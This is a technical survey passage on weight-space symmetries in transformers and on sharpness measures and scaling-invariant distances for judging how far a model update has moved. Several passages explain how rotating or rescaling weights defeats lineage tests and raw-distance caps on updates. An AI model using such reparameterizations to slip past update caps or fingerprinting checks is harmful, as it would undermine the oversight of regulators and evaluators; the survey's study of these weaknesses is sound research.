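Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) to represent the order of the tokens. RoPE splits each head's query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This puts a rotation $R_{m-n}$, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are, between the query and key matrices:

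$$s_{mn} = x_m\, W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^\top\, x_n^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ now cancels only if it commutes with these rotations, and the $M$ in the example doesn't. If the distance between the two tokens corresponds to a quarter turn, the second token's score is 1 with the original weights and −4 with the new weights.

Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE limits the function-preserving changes to the query and key weights to one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates. In a head with 128 coordinates, as in Llama-2-7B, this cuts the number of free parameters in $M$ from 16,384 to 128. The older sinusoidal encoding doesn't restrict these changes, because it only adds a position vector to each input.

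RoPE doesn't limit how far apart equivalent weights can be, because multiplying the queries by 1,000 and dividing the keys by 1,000 still leaves the attention scores unchanged. RoPE also doesn't act on the values, so an invertible change to a head's value matrix can still be cancelled by applying the inverse to its output matrix.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by making several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Changing the shared key matrix requires the same compensating change in every query head in the group.

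*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that when query heads share keys, each group of heads with the same keys has one independent query-key rotation, instead of one per head. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, find the same reduction for rotations between the value and output matrices. Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 query heads share 8 key matrices per layer, therefore has a quarter as many independent rotations as it would without sharing.

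### The gated MLP

The MLP in most current language models has three weight matrices, a gate projection $G$, an up-projection $U$ and a down-projection $D$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big[\sigma(xG) \odot (xU)\big]\,D,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ is usually SiLU, $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. SiLU isn't positively homogeneous, so the ReLU rescaling fails for the gate weights. But nothing nonlinear acts on $xU$ by itself. Multiplying column $i$ of $U$ by any nonzero $c_i$ and dividing row $i$ of $D$ by $c_i$ leaves the output unchanged, and $c_i$ can even be negative.

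Reordering the hidden units also preserves the function, as long as the columns of $G$ and $U$ and the rows of $D$ are reordered in the same way. General rotations don't preserve it. Bento and Seabra point out that SiLU and the product $\odot$ act entry by entry, while a rotation mixes the entries.

### Normalization and the residual stream

Before each attention layer and each MLP, the model normalizes the residual stream. RMSNorm, the usual method, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The next matrices multiply the same coordinates by their own weights. If a coordinate has gain 3, we can therefore set the gain to 1 and triple the corresponding row of each of those matrices without changing the model's output.

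With every gain set to 1, the whole residual stream can be rotated. A rotation $R$ preserves a vector's length and therefore its root mean square, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xR) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,R.$$

Every matrix that adds to the stream gains a factor of $R$ on its right, and every matrix that takes input from the stream gains a factor of $R^\top$ on its left, which cancels the $R$. *ARO* (2026) explains that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must use the same $R$ because they share one stream. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean before rescaling. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), this restricts $R$ to rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed.

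A random rotation moves a weight matrix about as far as replacing it with an unrelated random matrix of equal norm. On average, the squared distance between a matrix and its rotated copy is twice the matrix's squared norm, a relative displacement of about 1.41.

For Llama-2-7B, the value-output matrices provide about 16.8 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. The residual rotation provides another 8.4 million, and the remaining continuous symmetries add less than a million. Together these make about 26 million directions, or 0.4 percent of the number of weights, so an update in a random direction would lie almost entirely outside them. But the weights can move any distance along the scaling directions without changing the function.

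When two models undergo the same function-preserving change, the effect on the L2 distance between them depends on the symmetry:

| Function-preserving change | L2 distance when both models get the same change |
|---|---|
| Reordering heads or hidden units | stays the same |
| Rotating the residual stream, with gains of 1 | stays the same |
| Inserting a matrix between queries and keys, or values and outputs | stays the same only if the matrix is a rotation or reflection |
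| Scaling between up- and down-projections | can change |
| Moving gains into the next matrices | can change |

If only one of the two models undergoes the change, the L2 distance can change in every row.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, discourages extreme scalings. Bento and Seabra note that it has no effect on rotations, since every rotated copy has the same sum of squares.

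### Tests on real models

Engineers already rotate language models when compressing them. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) describes two such methods, QuaRot and SpinQuant, which rotate the residual stream and absorb the rotation into the neighboring weights. The rotated model would exceed a cap on raw distance from the original weights even before compression.

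Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, applied such changes to test whether weights can reveal that one model derives from another. They combined six transformations:

- reordering the residual coordinates
- reordering the MLP's hidden units
- rotating the residual stream
- rotating the queries and keys together
- replacing the normalization gains
- scaling the MLP matrices

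An earlier method compares products of weight matrices, chosen so that many symmetries cancel. Its three similarity scores were all between 0.99 and 1 when Llama-2-7B was compared with two of its ordinary fine-tuned versions. The scores fell to 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 when the model was compared with a transformed copy that computes exactly the same function, because the products canceled the rotations but not the replaced gains. Independently trained models scored between −0.01 and 0.13, so the method could not distinguish the copy from an unrelated model.

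Two of Zhu and colleagues' tests also failed on the transformed copy, because they work only if the hidden units are in the same order in both models. These tests gave p-values (the probability of so close a match between independent models) below $10^{-300}$ on ordinary fine-tuned models, but 0.52 and 0.32 on the transformed copy. A third test still worked, with a p-value below $10^{-300}$. It matches the two models' hidden units once by their gate activations and once by their up-projection activations, then checks whether the two matchings agree. The divergence between the models' output distributions also still worked, and was exactly zero for the transformed copy.

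The proof that the outputs stay the same covers only attention without RoPE, but Llama-2-7B uses RoPE. With RoPE, an arbitrary query-key rotation would change the outputs. The earlier method can still be defeated by rotating the residual stream and replacing the gains, neither of which RoPE affects.

The same experiments offer some support for raw distance. Zhu and colleagues compared the L2 distance between two models with the distances after 99 random reorderings of one model's units. For every related pair, the actual distance was smaller than all 99. This was true even for Llemma, which had trained on another 750 billion tokens, so long fine-tuning had not scrambled the order of its units. But if someone does scramble or rotate a model, the change is difficult to reverse. Zhu and colleagues solved for the rotation that best aligned two models, but this method also aligned independently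 trained models.

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, tested several similarity measures on rewritten copies of Llama-2-7B. When they reordered the MLP's hidden units, the cosine similarity of the affected weights fell from 1 to 0.00, which is a relative displacement of 1.41 for vectors of equal length. Measures based on the norms of the weight matrices stayed at 1.00. When they scaled the query matrices up and the key matrices down by the same factor, or the reverse, both the cosine similarity and the norm-based measures fell substantially as the factors became more extreme.

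Their own measure stayed at about 1 in both tests because, by design, it is unaffected by the two symmetries tested. It describes the shape of the distribution of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, for a weight matrix $W$, using only ratios between them. Reordering units doesn't change these eigenvalues, and scaling a matrix multiplies them all by the same number, which cancels in the ratios. But other symmetries, such as inserting a general invertible matrix between values and outputs or scaling each hidden unit differently, can change the ratios and therefore the measure.

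Zhang and colleagues designed their similarity measure to trace which base model a system came from. Fine-tuning barely affects it, which is useful for that purpose but makes it a poor measure of behavioral change. A Chinese-language version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.97 for similarity to the original, although the similarity of the two models' outputs on 300 prompts was only 0.03. The first-generation Llama-7B, an unrelated model, scored 0.92 against Llama-2-7B.

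Karasan tested whether the choice of coordinates also matters for a statistic computed from a model's internal activations. The statistic counts the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) that stand out from a shuffled version of the same data. A scoring method uses that count to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question.

The result of shuffling depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose all the activations lie along one line with variance 2. If the line coincides with a coordinate axis, shuffling each coordinate separately leaves the variance along that axis at 2, so the component doesn't stand out from the shuffled data. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate has variance 1, and shuffling breaks the correlation between them. The largest variance in the shuffled data is then close to 1, so the same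 component stands out.

Karasan rotated the residual streams of five small language models in five ways each and tested them on three sets of questions. The rotated models chose the same tokens as the originals on the verification prompts, and their log-probabilities differed by less than 0.0001. In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79 percent of the texts, and the judgment about evidence changed for 26 percent. Rerunning the shuffle with a different random seed, without rotating the model, changed none of 1,200 judgments. The counts changed by a median of only 2 from a typical value of 39, but that was enough to push many scores across the threshold.

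Two alternative scores, which use only the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them, changed by less than $10^{-7}$. They identified texts that contained the evidence about as well, so removing the dependence on coordinates did not clearly reduce accuracy.

### Finite precision

All these equivalences are exact for real numbers, but computers round the results of calculations. Reordering hidden units changes the order in which numbers are added, which can alter the last digits of the sum. Rotations introduce rounding errors throughout the network. Scaling by a power of two is exact unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. The largest number in standard 16-bit half precision is 65,504. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with showing that valid changes of this kind preserve a transformer's outputs to machine precision, including in models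 with RoPE.

Coarser rounding can break the equivalence. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned two models and compared versions with and without learned rotations, which by design did not affect the ordinary training updates. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better) on one passage of 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Weights | Without rotations | With rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
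| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 16-bit | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 4-bit | 27.69 | 16.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16-bit | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4-bit | 13.22 | 5.45 |

The rotations made no measurable difference at 16 bits but a large one at 4 bits. The spacing of the 4-bit grid depends on the largest value it covers, and a rotation changes that value. Two copies of a model that pass the same tests at 16 bits can therefore behave differently after compression to 4 bits, so each compressed copy needs its own tests.

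## The case for sharpness measures that survive rescaling

The obvious way to fix raw sharpness is to scale the permitted steps with the weights, so that equivalent copies of a network are tested with matching steps. Researchers who do this accept Dinh and colleagues' construction but treat it as an objection to how we measure steps. They still think it is worth knowing how well a network tolerates small weight changes, mainly because they expect tolerant networks to do better on new data.

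A corrected measure therefore has to give equivalent weights the same value, which can be checked with algebra. That value also has to predict something, and testing this requires experiments.

### Adaptive sharpness

In its worst-case form, raw sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, replace the ball with an ellipsoid whose width along each weight is proportional to that weight's size:

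$$S_\rho(\theta) = \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta), \qquad T_\theta = \mathrm{diag}(|\theta_1|, \dots, |\theta_p|).$$

Adaptive sharpness limits how far each weight can move in proportion to the weight's size. With $\rho = 0.1$, a weight of 1,000 can move by up to 100, and a weight of 0.001 by up to 0.0001.

The proof of invariance takes a few lines. Let $A$ be a diagonal matrix of positive factors that leaves the function unchanged, so that $L(A\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Rescaling the weights rescales their sizes, so $T_{A\theta} = A\,T_\theta$ and therefore $T_{A\theta}^{-1}A = T_\theta^{-1}$. Now write each perturbation of the rescaled copy as $\epsilon = A\epsilon'$:

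$$\max_{\|T_{A\theta}^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(A\theta + \epsilon) = \max_{\|T_{A\theta}^{-1}A\epsilon'\|_2 \le \rho} L(A(\theta + \epsilon')) = \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon'\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon').$$

The two copies also start from the same loss, so their adaptive sharpness is equal.

For small $\rho$, adaptive sharpness at a minimum is $\rho^2/2$ times the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian, $T_\theta H T_\theta$. In the two-weight network, wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$ and both weights are positive,

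$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 & 0 \\ 0 & w_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 & 0 \\ 0 & w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvalue is 2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(1000, 0.001)$, whereas the raw Hessian's was 2 at the first point and about a million at the second. The two points also agree for larger steps. At $\rho = 0.1$, the largest rise in the loss is 0.0107 for both copies, whereas within a ball of radius 0.1 it is 0.0107 for the first and about 5,000 for the second.

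Kwon and colleagues rule out dividing by the norm of a whole layer because it breaks the condition $T_{A\theta}^{-1}A = T_\theta^{-1}$ when units in the same layer are rescaled by different factors. The per-layer ratio fails for the same reason.

In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant $\eta$ to each diagonal entry of $T_\theta$ for numerical stability. This makes the invariance approximate, and the approximation is poor when some weights are much smaller than $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the top eigenvalue is 2.04 at $(1, 1)$ but about 122 at $(1000, 0.001)$.

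### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, correct the Hessian one layer at a time. They write the network as $f(x) = g(W\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute, $W$ is the weight matrix of the chosen layer and $g$ is the rest of the network. For any matrix $A$,

$$(W + WA)\,\phi(x) = W\,(\phi(x) + A\phi(x)),$$

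so changing the weights in proportion to themselves has the same effect as changing the features in proportion to themselves. A network that tolerates the first kind of change tolerates the second, and new inputs do produce slightly different features.

Their measure is

$$\kappa(W) = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'} \rangle\, \mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W$ and $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of the Hessian that holds second derivatives with respect to the weights in rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a large $\kappa$ means a sharp minimum. For the second layer of the two-weight network, the sum has a single term, $w_2^2 \cdot w_1^2$, which equals 1 for both copies.

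Relative flatness stays the same when we rescale whole layers, but it can change when we rescale individual units that feed the chosen layer. Consider the absolute-value network, $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, with half the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 as the loss. The outer layer has $\kappa = 2$. If we multiply the second unit's inner weight by 1,000 and divide its outer weight by 1,000, $\kappa$ rises to about 500,000. Petzka and colleagues fix this by dividing each feature by its spread over the sample and adjusting the next weights to compensate before computing $\kappa$, which gives $\kappa = 2$ for both the original and rescaled networks.

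Petzka and colleagues also state when flatness should matter. At a minimum of the loss, $\kappa$ controls the average damage from small feature changes, provided that those changes don't alter the correct answer. If the correct answer does change, a network that keeps giving its old answer is wrong. They tested this on artificial datasets by moving the classes closer together. As they did, the correlation between relative flatness and performance on new data weakened and then disappeared.

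### Why attention needs more than elementwise scaling

Adaptive sharpness stays the same when each weight is multiplied by its own factor, provided the network's function doesn't change. Attention scores also stay the same when the queries are multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$ and the keys by its inverse transpose. But $M$ generally mixes weights instead of rescaling each one, so adaptive sharpness can still change.

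A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the loss depends only on the first token's score with itself, so that only the top rows of the query and key matrices matter. Let those rows be $q = (1, 0)$ and $k = (1, 1)$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(q \cdot k - 1)^2$. The loss is zero, and the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian works out to

$$2\left[(q_1k_1)^2 + (q_2k_2)^2\right] = 2.$$

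Now insert the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1000 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows become $(1, 1000)$ and $(-999, 1)$. Their dot product is still 1, so the head computes the same function, but the eigenvalue is now about four million. Adaptive sharpness is therefore as arbitrary for attention as raw sharpness is for ReLU layers. Rotary encoding rules out this $M$ between queries and keys, but it can still be applied between the value and output matrices.

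*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) defines sharpness on a quotient space, in which each orbit of equivalent weights is a single point. Every small step in the weights splits into a part along the orbit, which doesn't change the function, and a part perpendicular to it. The paper's measure, geodesic sharpness, uses only perpendicular steps.

This requires a way of measuring length that gives matched steps in equivalent copies the same length. For a step $(\Delta_Q, \Delta_K)$ in the query and key matrices, one of their two choices for the squared length is

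$$\mathrm{Tr}\left[(W_Q^\top W_Q)^{-1}\Delta_Q^\top\Delta_Q\right] + \mathrm{Tr}\left[(W_K^\top W_K)^{-1}\Delta_K^\top\Delta_K\right].$$

Replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ turns the step $\Delta_Q$ into $\Delta_QM$, and the factors of $M$ cancel inside the trace. The same happens for the keys. If each matrix contains a single number, the formula divides each change by the size of the weight, as adaptive sharpness does.

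Geodesic sharpness then follows geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in this geometry. In the two-weight network, a geodesic multiplies both weights by the same factor $e^{bt}$, so their product goes from 1 to $e^{2b}$ at $t = 1$ from either starting copy. At $\rho = 0.1$, the largest rise in the loss is 0.0115 for both copies, slightly more than the 0.0107 for adaptive sharpness. For elementwise rescaling, replacing the geodesics with straight lines gives adaptive sharpness exactly.

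Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics of attention layers, so they use a second-order approximation there and keep the elementwise rule for all other weights. Rotating the whole residual stream can therefore still change the measured sharpness through the MLP weights. They acknowledge that removing some symmetries may take too much computation.

The length of a step in weight space can also be measured by how much the step changes the model's outputs. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly a model's output distribution changes as its weights move. It proves that the resulting sharpness is unchanged by smooth function-preserving changes at points where the gradient is zero. Dong and Cheng use a similar idea to derive an "effective curvature" for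 shallow networks.

### Early evidence that corrected sharpness predicts performance

The generalization gap is the difference between a network's loss or error on new data and on its training data. To test a sharpness measure, researchers train many networks, rank them by sharpness and by gap, and compare the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. The value of $\tau$ is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. A $\tau$ of 0.6 means that 80 percent of pairs of networks are in the same order in both rankings.

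Kwon and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (a technique that randomly switches off units during training). The $\tau$ with the generalization gap was 0.174 for raw sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness, which means the share of network pairs ordered correctly rose from 59 to 82 percent. The largest gain came among networks that differed only in weight decay, where the coefficient rose from −0.297 to 0.534. Weight decay directly changes the size of the weights, so a measure that depends on scale should do worst there. Among networks that differed only in dropout, however, the coefficient fell from 0.102 to −0.092.

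Petzka and colleagues compared 110 minima of LeNet5, a small image classifier, reached with different starting weights, learning rates, batch sizes and optimizers. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the trace of the Hessian, the norm of the weights, the Fisher–Rao norm or one other measure. The Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest correlation of all, even though it is also invariant to rescaling, so invariance alone does not explain why relative flatness did better. *Rényi Sharpness* likewise treats invariance in general as necessary but not sufficient for a correlation with generalization.

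### The 2023 tests on larger models

The early experiments used small networks and datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on models closer to those in use at the time, most of them transformers. It looked for a correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error, and for a weaker pattern in which the flattest models do well even if some sharp ones do too.

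Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, test error ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. Despite this wide range, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.

The next group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Nearly all of them were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not indicate which versions had the lowest error on ImageNet. On three altered test sets, which included sketches and unusually difficult photographs, the flatter models consistently did worse.

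The text experiment used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but on one set of questions designed to expose shortcuts, their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Size was only part of the explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and kept only those with at most 1 percent training error. Sharpness and test error correlated strongly among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation. Across the whole set, the correlations were 0.30 and −0.36. For the transformers, the correlation was −0.68 for one version of the measure.

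Their explanation is that sharpness tracks training settings, especially the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to produce flat minima. It can go with good performance when a network trains from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features the model already had. The correlation between sharpness and performance then changes sign, although the link between learning rate and sharpness stays the same.

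#### Sensitivity to the scale of the classifier

Another weakness of adaptive sharpness is that it can fall even when a classifier's predicted classes don't change. Once the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its final weights by a constant above 1 only makes it more confident. As the constant grows, the loss falls toward zero, and so does adaptive sharpness.

For a classifier with one weight $w$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-w})$, the adaptive curvature is $w^2p(1 - p)$, where $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$ is the probability of the correct class. The adaptive curvature is 0.166 at $w = 5$ and 0.0045 at $w = 10$, so doubling the weight reduces it by a factor of 37 without changing the classifier's decisions.

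Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed sharpness after dividing the scores for each input by their standard deviation across classes. This removes the effect of scale, but the correlations were still poor. The normalization also hides a real change in behavior, because a model that has become far more confident in all its answers gets the same normalized scores as before.

#### No single measure for all data

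They also give a reason to doubt that any one definition could work everywhere. Consider a model that predicts with a list of coefficients $\beta_i = u_iv_i$, each the product of two weights. On suitably standardized data, with a carefully chosen scaling of the perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. Both depend only on the function. Yet they disagree about which of these two solutions is flatter:

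| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

If only a few coefficients actually matter, the first solution is the kind that generalizes, and average-case sharpness favors it. If all of them matter, worst-case sharpness predicts generalization better. The right measure therefore depends on the data and can't be chosen from the weights alone.

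### Whether the missing symmetries explain the failure

Da Silva and colleagues suspected that adaptive sharpness had failed on transformers because it ignores the matrix symmetries of attention. They computed geodesic sharpness for the same 72 CLIP models and for 35 of the BERT models, along with 50 networks of the simple product form above. These are the correlations with the generalization gap, using two different ways of measuring length on the quotient space:

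| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first length | Geodesic, second length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Correcting for more symmetries strengthened the correlation in all three cases, which supports the paper's diagnosis. In an ablation on the BERT models using the first length, the new way of measuring length mattered much more than the curved paths.

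But two of the three correlations are negative. In about 85 percent of pairs of CLIP models, the flatter model has the larger gap, the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. In the BERT models, the flatter one is the better choice about two times in three. Da Silva and colleagues don't know what determines the sign and acknowledge that this limits the measure as a predictive tool. Someone with a new model and task would first need test results to learn whether flatter or sharper is better, and those results would already show much of what the measure was supposed to predict.

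Training techniques that improve generalization can also lead to sharper minima. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima. They measured sharpness with relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, so rescaling whole layers can't explain the results. Networks trained with these techniques, even SAM, often ended in sharper minima than those trained without them and still generalized better. They also tended to have more accurate confidence levels and perform better on corrupted images.

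As in the 2023 experiments, the relationship between flatness and the gap depended on which networks were compared. Flatter minima went with smaller gaps among networks trained without any of the techniques, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects how complex the learned function is. In their artificial classification tasks, tighter boundaries between classes gave sharper minima even when the network classified new data perfectly.

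### Adding a second measure and a larger step

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* reports a more favorable result using adaptive sharpness together with a measure of model complexity. It compares pairs of trained networks in which one is both flatter and simpler than the other, and counts how often the flatter, simpler one has the larger generalization gap. By chance, this would happen in about 50 percent of pairs.

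The study varies two things. One is the size of the perturbation. Curvature describes infinitely small steps, while the finite version adds random noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The other is the complexity measure, either the norm of the weights or a "function norm", which is the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting each input's average score. These are some of the contradiction rates for sharpness averaged over directions:

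| Networks | Complexity measure | Tiny steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | Weight norm | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | Function norm | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Four architectures pooled | Weight norm | 65.6% | 29.9% |
| Four architectures pooled | Function norm | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Vision transformer | Weight norm | 39.8% | 7.0% |
| Vision transformer | Function norm | 40.6% | 9.4% |
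| WideResNet without batch normalization | Weight norm | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | Function norm | 27.7% | 31.3% |

Batch normalization standardizes each unit's activity across a batch of examples, and removing it makes the networks harder to rank.

When sharpness is paired with the weight norm, measuring it over large steps greatly reduces the contradictions for the ResNet18 networks and the vision transformer. This is good evidence that the earlier studies lost information by looking only at curvature. However, none of the sixteen combinations of measures explained the last architecture's results well.

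The weight norm did well in some individual settings even though it isn't invariant to rescaling, perhaps because weight decay keeps the scales of the layers balanced. It failed when the study pooled different architectures. The function norm, which measures outputs on chosen inputs, did much better there. When sharpness is paired with the function norm, the pooled results hardly depend on how sharpness is defined.

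The large steps are also much bigger than many real updates. Noise half the size of each weight moves the whole network by roughly half its norm, while the DPO updates that Shiromani measured were typically hundreds of times smaller. Sharpness at the scale that best predicts generalization therefore averages over a region far wider than such an update, and we can learn little from it about the particular direction the update takes.

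### Quotient flatness

Miyagawa offers a theoretical reason for flatness to help after the symmetries are gone. Quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian on the quotient space. As with relative flatness, a large value means a sharp minimum. When the network fits its training data exactly under squared loss, it takes a simple form,

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|a_i\|^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the gradient of the output on training example $i$, measured on the quotient space. $F$ is thus the average squared sensitivity of the training outputs to changes that actually alter the function. In the two-weight network, with the elementwise way of measuring length, $F$ is 2 for both copies.

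The first theorem links $F$ to training. Near such a solution, a step of stochastic gradient descent multiplies a small displacement by $I - \eta A$, where $\eta$ is now the learning rate and $A$ averages the matrices $a_ia_i^\top$ over a random batch of $B$ examples. Suppose the solution is stable, meaning that a step doesn't increase the expected squared displacement in any direction. Adding up this condition over all directions gives

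$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}\,A] \ge \eta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}\,A^2].$$

The left side equals $2F$, and the right side is at least $\eta F^2/B$, so

$$F \le \frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

High learning rates and small batches can therefore settle only in flat solutions.

The second theorem links $F$ to new data. Suppose that all but a fraction $\delta$ of new inputs lie within a distance $h$ of some training input, and that the network is linear within each of those neighborhoods. Then the expected squared error is at most

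$$2\nu h^2\,(KF + \ell^2) + 4m^2\delta,$$

where $\nu$ describes how unevenly the data spread over the neighborhoods, $\ell$ limits how fast the true answer varies, $m$ limits the size of the outputs, and $K$ collects constants that depend on the first layer and the inputs.

The first theorem describes gradient descent on the quotient space, which, unlike ordinary gradient descent, behaves identically for equivalent copies. With $B = 1$, the bound allows the two-weight network a learning rate of up to 1, but an ordinary step from the unbalanced copy overshot by a wide margin at a rate of 0.1. The second theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so a network with a larger $F$ may still have the smaller error. High-dimensional data also rarely lie close to the training examples.

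Miyagawa checked the results on ReLU networks with one hidden layer and 25 training examples. All 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied the first bound. For the second bound, 28 of 32 training runs fitted the data, and all 28 had errors well below that bound. The test inputs came from within 0.15 of the training inputs, so the covering condition held by design. The exact formula for $F$ does not hold for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Miyagawa leaves deep networks to future work.

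### Changes that sharpness cannot detect

Even a perfect sharpness measure would describe only the loss around a single model. Subtracting one model's sharpness from another's doesn't give a distance between them, because very different functions can have the same sharpness.

For example, take a network with two hidden units and train it on one example, with input 1 and target 1. Two solutions are

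$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + 0\cdot\mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad f_2(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

Both solutions fit the example exactly. The second unit is inactive at input 1, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, and both solutions have a top eigenvalue of 2 under either the raw or the adaptive measure. An update from the first solution to the second would leave the loss and its sharpness unchanged, but the output at input −1,000 would change from 0 to 1,000.

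A language model can change in the same way. If the loss is computed only on ordinary text, its sharpness doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Evaluators could add such requests to the data used to compute the loss, but they would need to know which behaviors to test, and they could then test those directly on the updated model.

Worst-case adaptive sharpness comes closest to what the hospital with the self-updating diagnostic model would need. The maximum over the ellipsoid limits how much any update inside it can raise the measured loss. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues estimate that maximum with about 20 steps of gradient ascent, which can miss the worst point, so their estimate may be too low. The ellipsoid also allows no change to a weight that is zero, so the update from $f_1$ to $f_2$ lies outside it for every $\rho$.

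## The case for distances that ignore rescaling

Sharpness can't measure how far an update has moved, so a more direct fix is to use a distance between two sets of weights that doesn't depend on how either is scaled. Like raw distance, it would need no test inputs. For ReLU networks, one such distance provably limits how much the output can change on any input.

### Shared and separate rescaling

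Let $T$ and $T'$ be function-preserving rescalings. A distance $d$ is invariant under shared rescaling if

$$d(T\theta, T\theta') = d(\theta, \theta')$$

for every $T$, and invariant under separate rescaling if

$$d(T\theta, T'\theta') = d(\theta, \theta')$$

for every pair $T$ and $T'$.

The largest proportional change in any single weight passes the first test because a shared factor cancels from each ratio. Like the per-layer ratio, it fails the second test by giving a large value for two equivalent copies.

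This error can't occur with a distance that passes the second test. Any $\theta$ is at distance zero from itself, and rescaling only one of the two copies doesn't change the distance, so $d(\theta, T\theta) = 0$. Such a distance compares families of rescaled networks instead of individual points.

Shared invariance is enough if both models always go through the same conversion. A regulator needs separate invariance if a supplier might rebalance the updated model's layers before delivering it, either for engineering reasons or to get around the cap.

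### Products along paths

Any route from an input to an output through a hidden unit uses one of the unit's incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights. Rescaling the unit multiplies one of these weights and divides the other by the same factor, so the product of the weights along the route doesn't change.

The path-lifting, $\Phi(\theta)$, is the vector of these products, with one entry for each path $p$:

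$$\Phi_p(\theta) = \prod_{i \in p} \theta_i.$$

The two-weight network has a single path. Its product is $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the first copy and $1000 \times 0.001 = 1$ for the second. If the units have biases, there are also paths that start at a hidden unit and have its bias as the first factor. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged too.

The products also determine the output once we know which units are active. For a network with one output,

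$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_p a_p(\theta, x)\, x_p\, \Phi_p(\theta),$$

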